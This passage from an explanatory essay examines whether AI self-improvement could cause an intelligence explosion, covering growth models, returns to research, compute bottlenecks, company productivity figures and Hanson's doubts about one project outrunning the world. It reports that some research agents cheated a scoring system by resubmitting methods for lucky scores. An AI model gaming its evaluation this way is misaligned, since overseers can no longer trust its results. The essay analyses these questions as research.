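For any k other than 1, the solution is I = [1 + (1 − k)ct]^(1/(1 − k)). With k at 0.8, I reaches 2^5, or 32, when ct is 5, and each doubling takes 15% longer than the last. With k at 1.2, the bracket shrinks to zero at ct = 5. Because the exponent is −5, I grows past every finite level before ct reaches 5, and each doubling takes 13% less time than the last.

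So even a single capacity explodes only if returns are high enough. The mind with k = 0.8 still becomes 32 times better and never stops improving, so it could leave people far behind, but its percentage growth would keep slowing. The three minds are hard to tell apart at ct = 1, roughly when people would most want to know which one they have.

The value of k depends partly on the scale. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year on their capability scale, which is linear progress. By their conversion formula, the length of the tasks these models can complete grows about 7.6-fold a year, which is exponential. Fitting the equation therefore gives k = 0 on the first scale and k = 1 on the second. However, Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that changing the scale cannot create or remove a rise to infinity in finite time, provided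 that whenever one scale grows without limit, the other does too.

Ord also argues that the equation makes such a rise look too easy, because it assumes that every improvement takes effect at once. A mind has to finish designing and training its successor before it benefits. If the mind with k = 1.2 can install its improvements only at ct = 1, 2, 3 and so on, it reaches about 76 by ct = 5. That is still faster than exponential growth, but a finite number of finite improvements can't add up to infinity. The mind could reach infinity only if the time per generation shrank towards zero, quickly enough for the total time to stay finite.

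Training runs for the largest models can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that training and experiments could both keep getting faster, because better algorithms have historically made them more efficient. Ord accepts that generations could become much shorter but expects them to reach some minimum. Growth would then speed up for a while, settle into a very fast exponential, and level off as the system neared its limits.

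### The case that returns are high, and the reply

Yudkowsky illustrates the importance of returns with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons. Whether the reaction grows or dies out depends on the multiplication factor, the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. If neutrons stand for improvements, Chalmers's series of gains that halve each time has a factor of 0.5, so it dies out. Fermi's team raised the factor to 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons arrived late. Without the delay, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

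In Yudkowsky's explosive scenario, an AI reinvests its gains by rewriting its own software or getting hold of more computers, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. The opposite extreme is a "fizzle", in which results grow only with the logarithm of the effort. The natural logarithm of a million is about 13.8, so a mind that put in a million units of effort would gain about 13.8. If it reinvested that gain, its next result would be the same to four decimal places. In such a world, a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve little more than one. Yudkowsky associates Hanson with a scenario between the two extremes, steady exponential growth like that of the world economy.

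Yudkowsky's main evidence against the fizzle comes from human evolution. Natural selection did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. If each gain in intelligence had required exponentially more work than the last, the later step should have taken far longer. He calls this argument "incredibly oversimplified", but reaches roughly the same conclusion from a more careful version.

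If the argument is right, it implies quite a high k. Suppose a mind does design work in proportion to its intelligence. If a fixed amount of that work always adds the same amount of intelligence, k is 1. If it instead multiplies intelligence by a fixed factor, k is 2, as in Chalmers's speed explosion, where each doubling takes half as long as the one before. We cannot tell from fossils which case is closer to the truth, because they provide no scale of intelligence. Natural selection also works by keeping lucky mutations, whereas a designer needs good ideas and may run out of them.

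Economists have good evidence that ideas get harder for designers to find. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues reported in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as showing that steady progress in traditional industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, requires ever more research.

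Harder ideas do not by themselves rule out an explosion, because the number of researchers may grow too. Many recent models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1 − β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ allows for researchers who duplicate one another's work. At λ = 0.6, twice as many researchers make only 1.5 times as much progress. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 0.4, each doubling of A reduces the percentage growth rate by about a quarter if nothing else changes.

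With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β, or 0.6 in this example, and growth slows down. But if A is the efficiency of AI software and AI systems do the research, doubling A lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. L then rises with A, the exponent becomes 1 + λ − β, or 1.2 in the example, and growth explodes. This happens whenever λ exceeds β, meaning that adding researchers speeds up progress more than the scarcity of ideas slows it down.

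Ord points out that this is really an explosion of labour, because the model produces more copies of an equally clever researcher. A system that also got cleverer could do better, so he treats such models as something of a lower bound. They also depend little on the single-capacity view. A machine with a thousand separately acquired skills would fit the equation as well as one with a single skill, if those skills together covered all of AI research.

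### Growth with ten stocks

On the many-stocks view, ability at research depends on several stocks of skill and knowledge. How much it helps to increase some of them depends on whether they can make up for the others. Economists describe this with an average that has a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES for short. For ten equally important stocks, x₁ to x₁₀, it is

Y = [(x₁^ρ + … + x₁₀^ρ)/10]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

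Y is the combined output of the ten stocks, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between them. As σ becomes very large, the stocks become perfect substitutes and Y approaches their ordinary average. At σ = 1, Y is the tenth root of their product. At σ = 0.5, Y is ten divided by the sum of 1/x₁ through 1/x₁₀. As σ approaches zero, every stock becomes strictly necessary and Y approaches the smallest stock.

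Suppose all ten stocks start at 1, then nine rise to 100 and one stays at 1. At σ = 0.5, output is 10/(9/100 + 1), or about 9. If the nine stocks kept rising forever, the 9/100 would shrink toward zero but the 1 would remain, so output could never pass 10 while the last stock stayed at 1.

To make this a feedback loop, let each stock that can improve grow at the rate c·Y^1.2, the rule under which the single capacity exploded at ct = 5. The last column shows when output would explode if the tenth stock never improved.

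| Elasticity σ | Output with nine stocks at 100 | Ceiling while the tenth is stuck | Explosion at ct = |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | 90 | none | 5.6 |
| 1 | 63 | none | 12.5 |
| 0.8 | 46 | 10,000 | never |
| 0.5 | 9 | 10 | never |
| 0 (all strictly needed) | 1 | 1 | never |

If the tenth stock grows like the rest, all ten stay equal, and output follows the same path as the single capacity, whatever the elasticity. An explosion at ct = 5 is therefore possible with many stocks, even a thousand. At σ = 0.5, a thousand stocks with a hundred stuck would have the same ceiling of 10 as ten stocks with one stuck. The number of stocks matters much less than whether they substitute for one another and whether all of them can grow.

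This weakens a common form of the many-stocks argument, which infers slow progress from the variety of human skills alone. Anyone arguing for slow progress has to name a stock that the machine needs and cannot quickly increase, such as results from slow physical experiments. Anyone arguing for an explosion has to show more than rapid growth in most of the stocks, because that is not enough when the elasticity is low. Fast early growth can also be misleading. At σ = 0.5, output rises more than fivefold as the nine stocks go from 1 to 10, then less than twofold however far they go after that.

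Cunningham and colleagues give the example of training an AI model through two processes, each of which uses half of the total computing power. If AI reduces the computing power needed for only one of them, the total can fall by at most half. This corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5. They expect AI to help with some parts of training more than others, which would produce "growth spurts" that end when the unimproved part uses most of the computing power.

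A stuck stock may matter less than the table suggests. If each stock is the work of one team, and machines take over nine teams' work, the nine displaced teams can join the tenth. Ten times as many people might then do ten times as much of the last task, which would raise the ceiling at σ = 0.5 from 10 to 100. The actual increase would probably be smaller, because people would get in one another's way. Yudkowsky also notes that an intelligent agent, unlike uranium slowed by a control rod, would look for ways around whatever was holding it back. A better mind might find a method that does not require the tenth stock at all, in effect raising the elasticity. But this works only if such a method exists and is easier to find than the missing stock.

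*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models an AI developer whose research tasks are complements, with an elasticity σ between 0 and 1, and some of those tasks can be done only by people. Better technology helps in two ways. Greater efficiency gets more AI research out of each computer, which is like raising the nine stocks that can already grow. Greater capability shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do, which is like freeing the tenth. If that share falls from 10% to 5% and the amount of human work on each remaining task stays the same, the ceiling at σ = 0.5 rises from 10 to 20. The model deliberately leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments.

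### Estimates of the returns to software research

To find out whether λ exceeds β, researchers usually estimate the ratio λ/β, called the return to research effort, or r. An explosion requires r above 1. In the earlier example, with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, r is 1.5. When progress is steady, r also equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, which is how Cunningham and colleagues measure it. If efficiency doubles twice in the time research effort doubles once, r is 2.

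Eth and Davidson concluded in a paper for the research organisation Forethought that the empirical evidence is consistent with the feedback overcoming diminishing returns if AI automates AI research. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill examined three subfields of AI research in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Their central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, as Chan and colleagues report. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else got in the way, Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

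These estimates are a better guide to the past than to what an AI workforce would do. Ho and Whitfill call for experiments because the data are weak and the usual models probably have the wrong form. Companies also bought more computers during the same years that they hired more researchers. If some of the progress came from the computers, crediting it all to the researchers makes r too high. Adding AI researchers without adding computers for their experiments could then bring much less progress than the historical record suggests.

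A commenter on Ho and Whitfill's post doubts the whole approach and would rather study what prevents AI systems from doing particular research tasks. That seems a fair complaint about the estimates, since they all assume full automation and none shows that it will happen. But anyone who expects full automation still needs to know r.

### Whether researchers can replace computing power

Researchers test most AI ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. A million AI systems doing research on the computers of a thousand human researchers might spend most of their time waiting for access. But they might also design better experiments, drop bad ideas earlier and learn more from small models. The elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power measures how easily extra labour can make up for scarce computing power.

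Suppose that labour and computing power have equal weight in research, and that labour rises a hundredfold while computing power stays the same. At an elasticity of about 2.5, research output rises about 35-fold. At an elasticity of 0.5, it nearly doubles. At an elasticity of zero, it does not rise.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this number from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. A company that can easily replace people with computers should buy many more computers per researcher when computers get cheaper relative to wages. Whitfill and Wu therefore compared changes in research computing power per staff member with changes in wages relative to the price of computing power, using 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

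Their baseline estimate of the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which means that labour and computing power substitute for each other easily. But useful experiments may have to get larger as companies train larger models, so the scarce input might be the number of experiments close to the size of the best models. When they changed the baseline to assume this, the estimate was −0.10. The model does not allow a negative elasticity, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At an elasticity of zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

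If the elasticity is above 1, an explosion is possible whenever returns to research are high enough. If it is below 1, computing power eventually limits research, and a software explosion is possible only if each advance makes the next so much easier that a fixed number of human researchers would have caused an explosion anyway. Whitfill and Wu find this condition fairly implausible, and the record of other industries counts against it.

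Neither estimate deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing power, so they assumed that it was a third of training computing power at every company in every year. The number of large experiments a company can run is the ratio of research to training computing power. That ratio never changes in their data, so the data can't be used to estimate how well other inputs replace large experiments. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The baseline estimate is also unreliable, because companies were competing to train larger models throughout the period and would have bought more computers per employee even if computers were a poor substitute for people.

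Later work has not settled the matter, and Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. Small experiments may not show much about what works in the largest models, but researchers can already predict some results across large differences in size, and better methods might let them predict more. If every important experiment has to be large, making software more efficient would help less than Eth and Davidson hope. Whitfill and Wu note that the same advance reduces the computing power needed for experiments and for the full training run by the same proportion. A company that used the computing power it saved to train a better model would have to scale up its experiments to match, so it could run no more of them than before.

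Computing power could also limit progress by capping the gains from better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues discuss work by Hans Gundlach and others, who found that algorithms have improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year for large models and about 1.5 for small ones. As an extreme case, suppose that capability is training computing power T multiplied by the quality of the algorithms A, but that A counts only up to the level of T. With T fixed at 100, capability stops at 10,000 however good the algorithms become. Yet companies may have found algorithms that suit large models because they were building large models. An AI with a fixed supply of computers would have good reason to look for algorithms that don't depend on increasing computing power.

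A shortage of computers need not be permanent, because better AI brings in more revenue, which developers can spend on more computers and data. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows by a factor of about 3.3 a year. If computing power were the only scarce stock, output would grow in proportion to it, by the same factor. That is very fast by ordinary standards, but the chip industry would set the pace, so it would not be an explosion driven by software.

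Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies could measure the elasticity directly by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. This would be expensive with people but cheaper with AI workers. An even cheaper method would be to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computers or both.

### How strong the loop is now

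Cunningham and colleagues avoid estimating the elasticity and ask how strong the whole loop is at present. They look for a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI systems alone are enough to make AI progress speed up, without any growth in staff or computing power. This does not require full automation, and full automation does not guarantee it. In a simplified form, their condition is

(return to research) × (rise in research effort per unit of capability) × (rise in capability from more efficient algorithms) > 1

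They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They set the return to research, r, at 1, based on estimates that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year. By comparing models that used different amounts of computing power, they estimate that capability rises about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of efficiency, or about 15 points for each tenfold increase in efficiency.

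The remaining number is how much one ECI point increases research effort. It has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, to sustain the loop. At 15%, the same company does 15% more research with a model that is one point better. The extra research makes algorithms about 15% more efficient in the long run, which produces a model about one point better again. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

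Nobody has directly measured how much each point raises productivity. Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Studies at the time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey that Anthropic published in April 2026, its staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of the 15% needed for a self-sustaining loop. Such a loop would have required a nearly twelvefold increase over the same 16 points (e^(16/6.5)).

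At 9%, each point of improvement leads to about 0.56 of a point more, which is the multiplication factor in the terms of Fermi's reactor. On this estimate, the same equations imply that AI already more than doubles the pace of its development set by growth in staff and computing power, but that progress would slow down if that growth stopped.

The 9% is probably too high for the period as a whole. It relies on people's estimates of their own productivity, and speeding up a researcher's tasks does not speed up the experiments the researcher is waiting for. In a METR survey in early 2026, technical workers reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. But an average over more than a year hides any recent change. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising, and they cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing power devoted to running coding models grew 100-fold in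 six months. Chan and colleagues, who use the same calculation, say newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

The threshold itself is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 1.5 to 10 times a year. The table shows what happens to their threshold if research effort still triples every year:

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Extra research effort needed per ECI point |
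|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

In the last row, which comes from a more recent estimate covering every part of AI training, the 9% estimate is already above the threshold. But research effort may have grown faster than threefold lately, which would push the threshold back up. The judgement that the loop is not yet self-sustaining is therefore reasonable, but the data are poor, and an error of a factor of two in one input would overturn it.

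One experiment suggests that part of the self-improvement loop is weak. METR researchers had an AI agent speed up the training of a small language model and recorded the gains as its spending rose. The agent found some improvements cheaply, but its progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars, whereas spending on human labour kept producing results. This supports the idea that current agents run out of improvements after finding the easy ones, at least on one well-studied problem, though the agent's curve comes from a single run.

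The calculation also treats capability as one number, a simplification it takes from the index. A point gained through better programming probably adds more to AI research than a point gained through better map reading. To allow for this, Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capability, which helps to improve algorithms, from broad capability, which is useful in the wider economy. Only narrow capability has to feed the loop, so algorithms could improve at a growing rate while broad capability rose slowly, for instance because other fields lacked the necessary data.

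In that case a measure of AI progress might rise sharply without much changing outside software. Ord's example is the time horizon, METR's measure of the length of tasks that a model can complete. If the time horizon rose to infinity, that would show only that a system had become perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in METR's collection. The system might still be poor at learning from a few examples or producing original ideas.

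## Whether AI research takes one skill or many

An AI only has to be good at AI research to start an intelligence explosion. It could learn medicine, war and business later. Someone can therefore accept most of the many-stocks view of human skills and still expect very fast self-improvement. Whether they are right depends partly on whether a machine that becomes good at one part of AI research also becomes good at the others.

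### The reply that one domain is enough

According to this reply, an AI that has mastered AI research builds a better AI researcher, which builds a better one still, and the resulting machine then moves on to other fields. AI researchers already build systems that surpass them at particular tasks. DeepMind's staff did not have to play Go as well as Lee Sedol to build a program that beat him. A much better researcher could presumably do the same for surgery or trading.

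Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Will Douglas Heaven in an interview for *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* that he does not expect systems "as smart as people in all ways" by 2028. He argues that AI systems can transform the world without matching people in every way. Anthropic expects, in *When AI builds itself*, that systems able to automate AI research would have skills that transfer to the rest of science. The post offers no experiment to support this, and studies of training have found that transfer between subjects is patchy.

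The argument is stronger about how an intelligence explosion would start than about how it would spread to other fields. Learning a new field takes a good learning method and either data or a way to practise. AlphaFold needed decades of laboratory results, and Anthropic accepts that more intelligence "can't learn what a drug does over decades of use". A self-improvement loop confined to AI research might therefore produce a superhuman programmer long before a superhuman doctor.

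A critic can also dispute the premise that AI research is one skill. If it takes many separate skills, the many-stocks view applies even within AI research, the one domain assumed to be an exception.

### The tasks inside AI research

Epoch AI divides AI research into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. For example, a team that wants its model to make fewer arithmetic mistakes first decides that this is worth the time, then designs a comparison between a model trained on extra exercises and one trained without them. The team writes the exercises and the code, runs the training, works out whether any difference is real, and tells colleagues.

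OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses this breakdown to sort the text that coding agents produced for the company's researchers. (An agent is a language model that can run programs and work through a task on its own.) In January 2026 the agents mostly wrote code. By August they were producing more in every category, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of their output.

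The small share for planning is weaker evidence than it seems. Deciding to drop a project takes one sentence, while its code may take thousands of lines, so human researchers would also produce far more code than planning. Tests of the separate tasks are more informative.

### Writing code and running experiments

Agents are strongest at engineering, where the companies' claims and outside tests largely agree. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. On the most open-ended programming tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time, up 50 percentage points in six months, although another copy of Claude judged the results. When an upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude took about two hours to find the obscure setting responsible, which Anthropic says would normally have taken two to three days.

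Outside the companies, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on two research projects, with six days for each. The agents rented computers, repaired them when they crashed, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the papers. Before the test, nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. The agents fixed every problem of this kind except one, a bug in the software that ran them.

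Anthropic also gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. In doublings of speed, that is 1.6 for Opus 4, 2 for the person and 5.7 for Mythos Preview.

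Anthropic warns that the 52-fold speedup depends heavily on how much waste the starting code contained, so nobody should expect real training to speed up that much. The agent in METR's experiment soon ran out of improvements on a similar but well-studied problem, where people had probably already found most of the easy ones. Still, every model started with the same code, so the rise from 3 to 52 reflects a real gain in skill at this kind of work.

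### Finding a method when someone supplies the score

Agents can invent training methods if they get a score for each attempt, even though this sounds much harder than speeding up code. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set agents to work on ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as agreeing with users who are wrong or lying under pressure. Chen and Kirchner are affiliated with Anthropic, so this is not an independent test.

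Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each behaviour in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research and the other agents' results, write up a method, train a small model with it for about half an hour, and receive a score. Each behaviour had three to five benchmarks, and the score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

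share = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A method that raises a model's score from 40% to 70% achieves half of the possible improvement. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks using the geometric mean, which drops sharply if the result on any one benchmark is very low. A method that achieves 90%, 90% and 1% of the possible improvement on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of about 60% but a geometric mean of about 20%.

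The agents found methods that reduced all ten behaviours. The methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For seven of the behaviours, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose methods. The agents' best method beat the best human method on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the people never saw a score and could not revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, which makes it look better than it is. If all 150 methods were equally good and each score had a typical random error of 2 points, the top score would be about 5 points above the average by luck alone.

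More surprisingly, thirty runs that began from a human researcher's idea did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose where to start. At least on these problems, the agents did not need a person to give them a starting point, although people had already chosen the behaviours and assembled the benchmarks.

One experiment comes close to the loop that Good described. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the trained model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. However, the training was meant to improve the model's behaviour, and an intelligence explosion would require the same success at making models more capable.

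### Choosing questions and judging results

Open research questions have no ready-made score, so some developers have tested agents by submitting their papers to conferences. In 2025, one of three papers by AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold for a workshop. But reviewers are inconsistent. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. Developers can also submit many papers and report only the ones that were accepted.

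Kirgis and colleagues therefore took the main questions from two good papers that were not yet public, and asked the papers' authors to grade what the agents wrote. In one project, the agents had to find out whether researchers can split a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by adjusting the model's parameters. In the other, they had to develop an alarm that goes off when a model that makes predictions from tables becomes less accurate on new data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 per project to spend on the model, plus computers for experiments.

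The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They were impressed by the literature reviews, and the agents' first ideas resembled the authors' own early ones. But the agents tested those ideas on small or artificial data sets and gave them up too soon. The agent on the personality project had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The other agent discarded six approaches within 14 hours, then spent the remaining days arguing that no good alarm was possible. The author who graded that paper called this argument a "proof by example" fallacy.

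The agents could also ask AI reviewers for criticism, and the built-in reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A second system, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried the alarm project and made many of the same mistakes, although it ran out of money in just over two days.

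The test covered only two projects, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the test's designers are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Six days is also a short time to match work that took the original researchers months, but this is a weaker excuse because the agents didn't use all the time and money they had.

Anthropic tested a smaller kind of judgement, choosing what to try next. It found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the model's choice with the researcher's. It judged the model's choice better 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026.

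Since the people had gone wrong in all of these cases, any sensible alternative had a good chance of looking better. In 127 other cases, where the person's move was strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If strong and weak moves were equally common in real work, a model that won 64% of the time against weak moves and 20% against strong ones would win about 42% overall. The rise from 51% to 64% is still a sign of progress, although it is only about twice the difference that chance would typically produce in samples this small.

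### The companies' overall figures

Anthropic and OpenAI have also tried to measure the whole process. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, "leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. That share was below 1% in February. Claude did none of the measured work without people.

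Anthropic derived the 26% from its internal messages and documents, and used its own models to rate the work. Outsiders cannot check the ratings, or whether the method counts an afternoon of debugging the same as a decision about what to train next. The figure is also a share of the work, so it does not directly measure speed.

OpenAI says that, by its own measurements, it has built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. But over six months, people had to step in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks of only four to eight hours. This is consistent with OpenAI's claim, since interns also need help, and its latest systems may need less help than the six-month figure suggests. The figure does show how much progress OpenAI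 still has to make to reach its March 2028 goal of an automated researcher that, as Fortune (2026) describes it, could set its own questions.

Anthropic's various figures look inconsistent until one notices how much of the process each covers:

| What Anthropic measured | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of code on the fixed optimisation problem | April 2026 | 52 times the starting speed |
| Code merged per engineer per day | Spring 2026 | 8 times the 2024 level |
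| Researchers' estimates of their own output | March 2026 | 4 times what they would produce without AI |
| Pace of AI research as a whole | August 2026 | Less than 2 times the pace without AI |

The last row comes from a risk report that Anthropic published in August. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) quotes Anthropic's view that AI has made research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. The gain is smaller in measures that cover more of the work, as one would expect if some tasks have sped up enormously and others hardly at all. Anthropic says that human code review has already become a new bottleneck.

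Part of the gap may exist because the larger numbers are exaggerated. Anthropic itself says the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates productivity. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses an earlier Anthropic report, cites research showing that answers to such staff surveys can be badly calibrated. It also objects that Anthropic's argument overlooks how much research could accelerate before machines do all of it.

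Most of the impressive figures come from companies that sell these systems and choose what to publish. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, says the public depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases". Anthropic did publish the unflattering 20% and the estimate of less than a doubling, which makes its other numbers a little easier to believe. The outside test by Kirgis and colleagues supports the companies' claims about engineering, but not the idea that skill at engineering has brought skill at research with it.

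### Whether the weak tasks lack knowledge, judgement or feedback

The agents that produced the two rejected papers may have lacked judgement about when to drop an idea and when to keep working on it. A shortage of facts hardly explains the rejections, since the agents had read the literature and the AI reviewers had told them about most of the flaws that the human experts later found. Published papers describe what worked, but seldom how researchers decided to abandon an idea or give it another month. A model that learns from papers therefore sees few examples of the decision that these agents got wrong.

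The models also seemed to judge time poorly. One declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline, just after receiving another bad review. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models learn from human writing how long tasks take people, and do not account for their own ability to revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours.

The evidence suggests that the agents failed more from poor judgement than from ignorance. The AI reviewers listed the fatal problems among many trivial ones, and the agents mostly dealt with the trivial ones. Even so, the researchers disagreed about how to describe the failure, as some saw a lack of creativity and others thought the agents had stuck to an early conclusion.

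Settling on an approach too early seems to be a weakness partly separate from other research skills. In trial runs without step-by-step reasoning, the agents wrote badly and skimmed the literature. Turning the reasoning up improved both but did little to stop them from committing to an approach too early. This small experiment bears directly on whether AI research takes one skill or many.

Kirgis and colleagues also asked a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, to study the failed trials and improve the agents' instructions and tools. Fable 5 gave too much weight to a single result and made sweeping changes that did not address the main problems. Anthropic had deliberately limited its ability to do advanced AI research, so its poor performance is weaker evidence against self-improvement than it would otherwise be.

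The third possibility is that agents do well when they get quick feedback on whether they are succeeding. Claude Opus 4.8 did the work in both studies, and it succeeded on all ten problems that came with a score and on neither of the two that did not. The comparison is only suggestive, because the studies also had different standards for success. One required a method that made a model behave better than before, and the other required a paper that convinced an expert.

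The alarm project also complicates this explanation, because a researcher can measure how good an alarm is. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the agent's best method scored 0.76 on artificial data and 0.60 on real data. The agent could have built a realistic test early on and used the scores as feedback to improve its method, but it did not see that artificial data made a poor test.

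In the study by Chen and colleagues, people picked several quite different benchmarks for each behaviour. When agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others, so good feedback partly depends on somebody's judgement about what to measure. Even then, 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods involved cheating, usually by resubmitting the same method in the hope of getting a better score by luck.

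For some research decisions, good feedback is slow as well as hard to design. Five agents can try 150 methods in two days if each takes about half an hour. If each trial took five days, the same search would take 150 days. It may take months to learn whether a question was worth asking, so neither people nor machines get much practice at choosing questions. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) adds that in the vaguer parts of safety research, people and agents may miss the same errors. Training would then reward work that only looks convincing.

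Anthropic is more hopeful and suggests that AI systems may learn "research taste" after failing at it for a while, as they did with explaining jokes. It also argues that most progress comes from routine work, and that setting the direction is only a single-digit percentage of the work. If that share were 5% and everything else took no time, research would go 20 times faster even if machines never learned to set the direction. Today's speedup is far smaller, at less than twofold, and the rejected papers show that a bad choice of direction can waste a lot of competent engineering.

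Wasted engineering matters less as engineering gets cheaper. A company could let agents pursue a thousand badly chosen questions and keep the few good answers, provided that something can recognise them without taking too much of a person's time. The test by Kirgis and colleagues doesn't show whether AI reviewers can do this. The reviewers' mostly negative verdicts agreed with the experts', but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. An easy way to find out whether the reviewers can recognise good work would be to show them the human authors' versions too, without saying which was which.

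## Whether one project could outrun the rest of the world

Even if AI systems learn to do all of AI research and progress speeds up, it could speed up in a dozen companies at once. A local explosion requires one project to improve so much faster than everyone else that it becomes more powerful than the rest of the world combined.

Hanson doubts that one project could outrun the rest of the world, though he accepts that growth could become very fast. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a 2023 passage in which he says the world economy may one day double every few months, compared with about every fifteen years now. He denies only that a single machine, built with a tiny fraction of the world's resources, could lose to one person with ordinary tools and then take over the world within weeks.

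### Thousands of modules

Hanson restated his case in 2014, after reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In steps, it runs roughly like this:

1. Intelligence is just the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many of them.
2. Doing well at a wide range of tasks takes thousands of good modules, and so does innovating across that range.
3. To innovate much faster than the whole world, a project needs much better versions of most of those modules.
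4. No single change can supply them, because a system's overall architecture has usually mattered less than getting many details right.
5. Better software makes it easier to write more software, but this helps everyone else nearly as much as it helps the project.
6. So there is "no one place to improve it", and one project can't pull far ahead.

Hanson bases step 4 on his nine years as an AI researcher, when he never saw one reasonable architecture do vastly better than another. He thought a project that specialised in innovation itself would have to become better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning. He compares people who expect a local explosion to someone in the year 1000 who hears that industry is coming and pictures a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it about in the town square.

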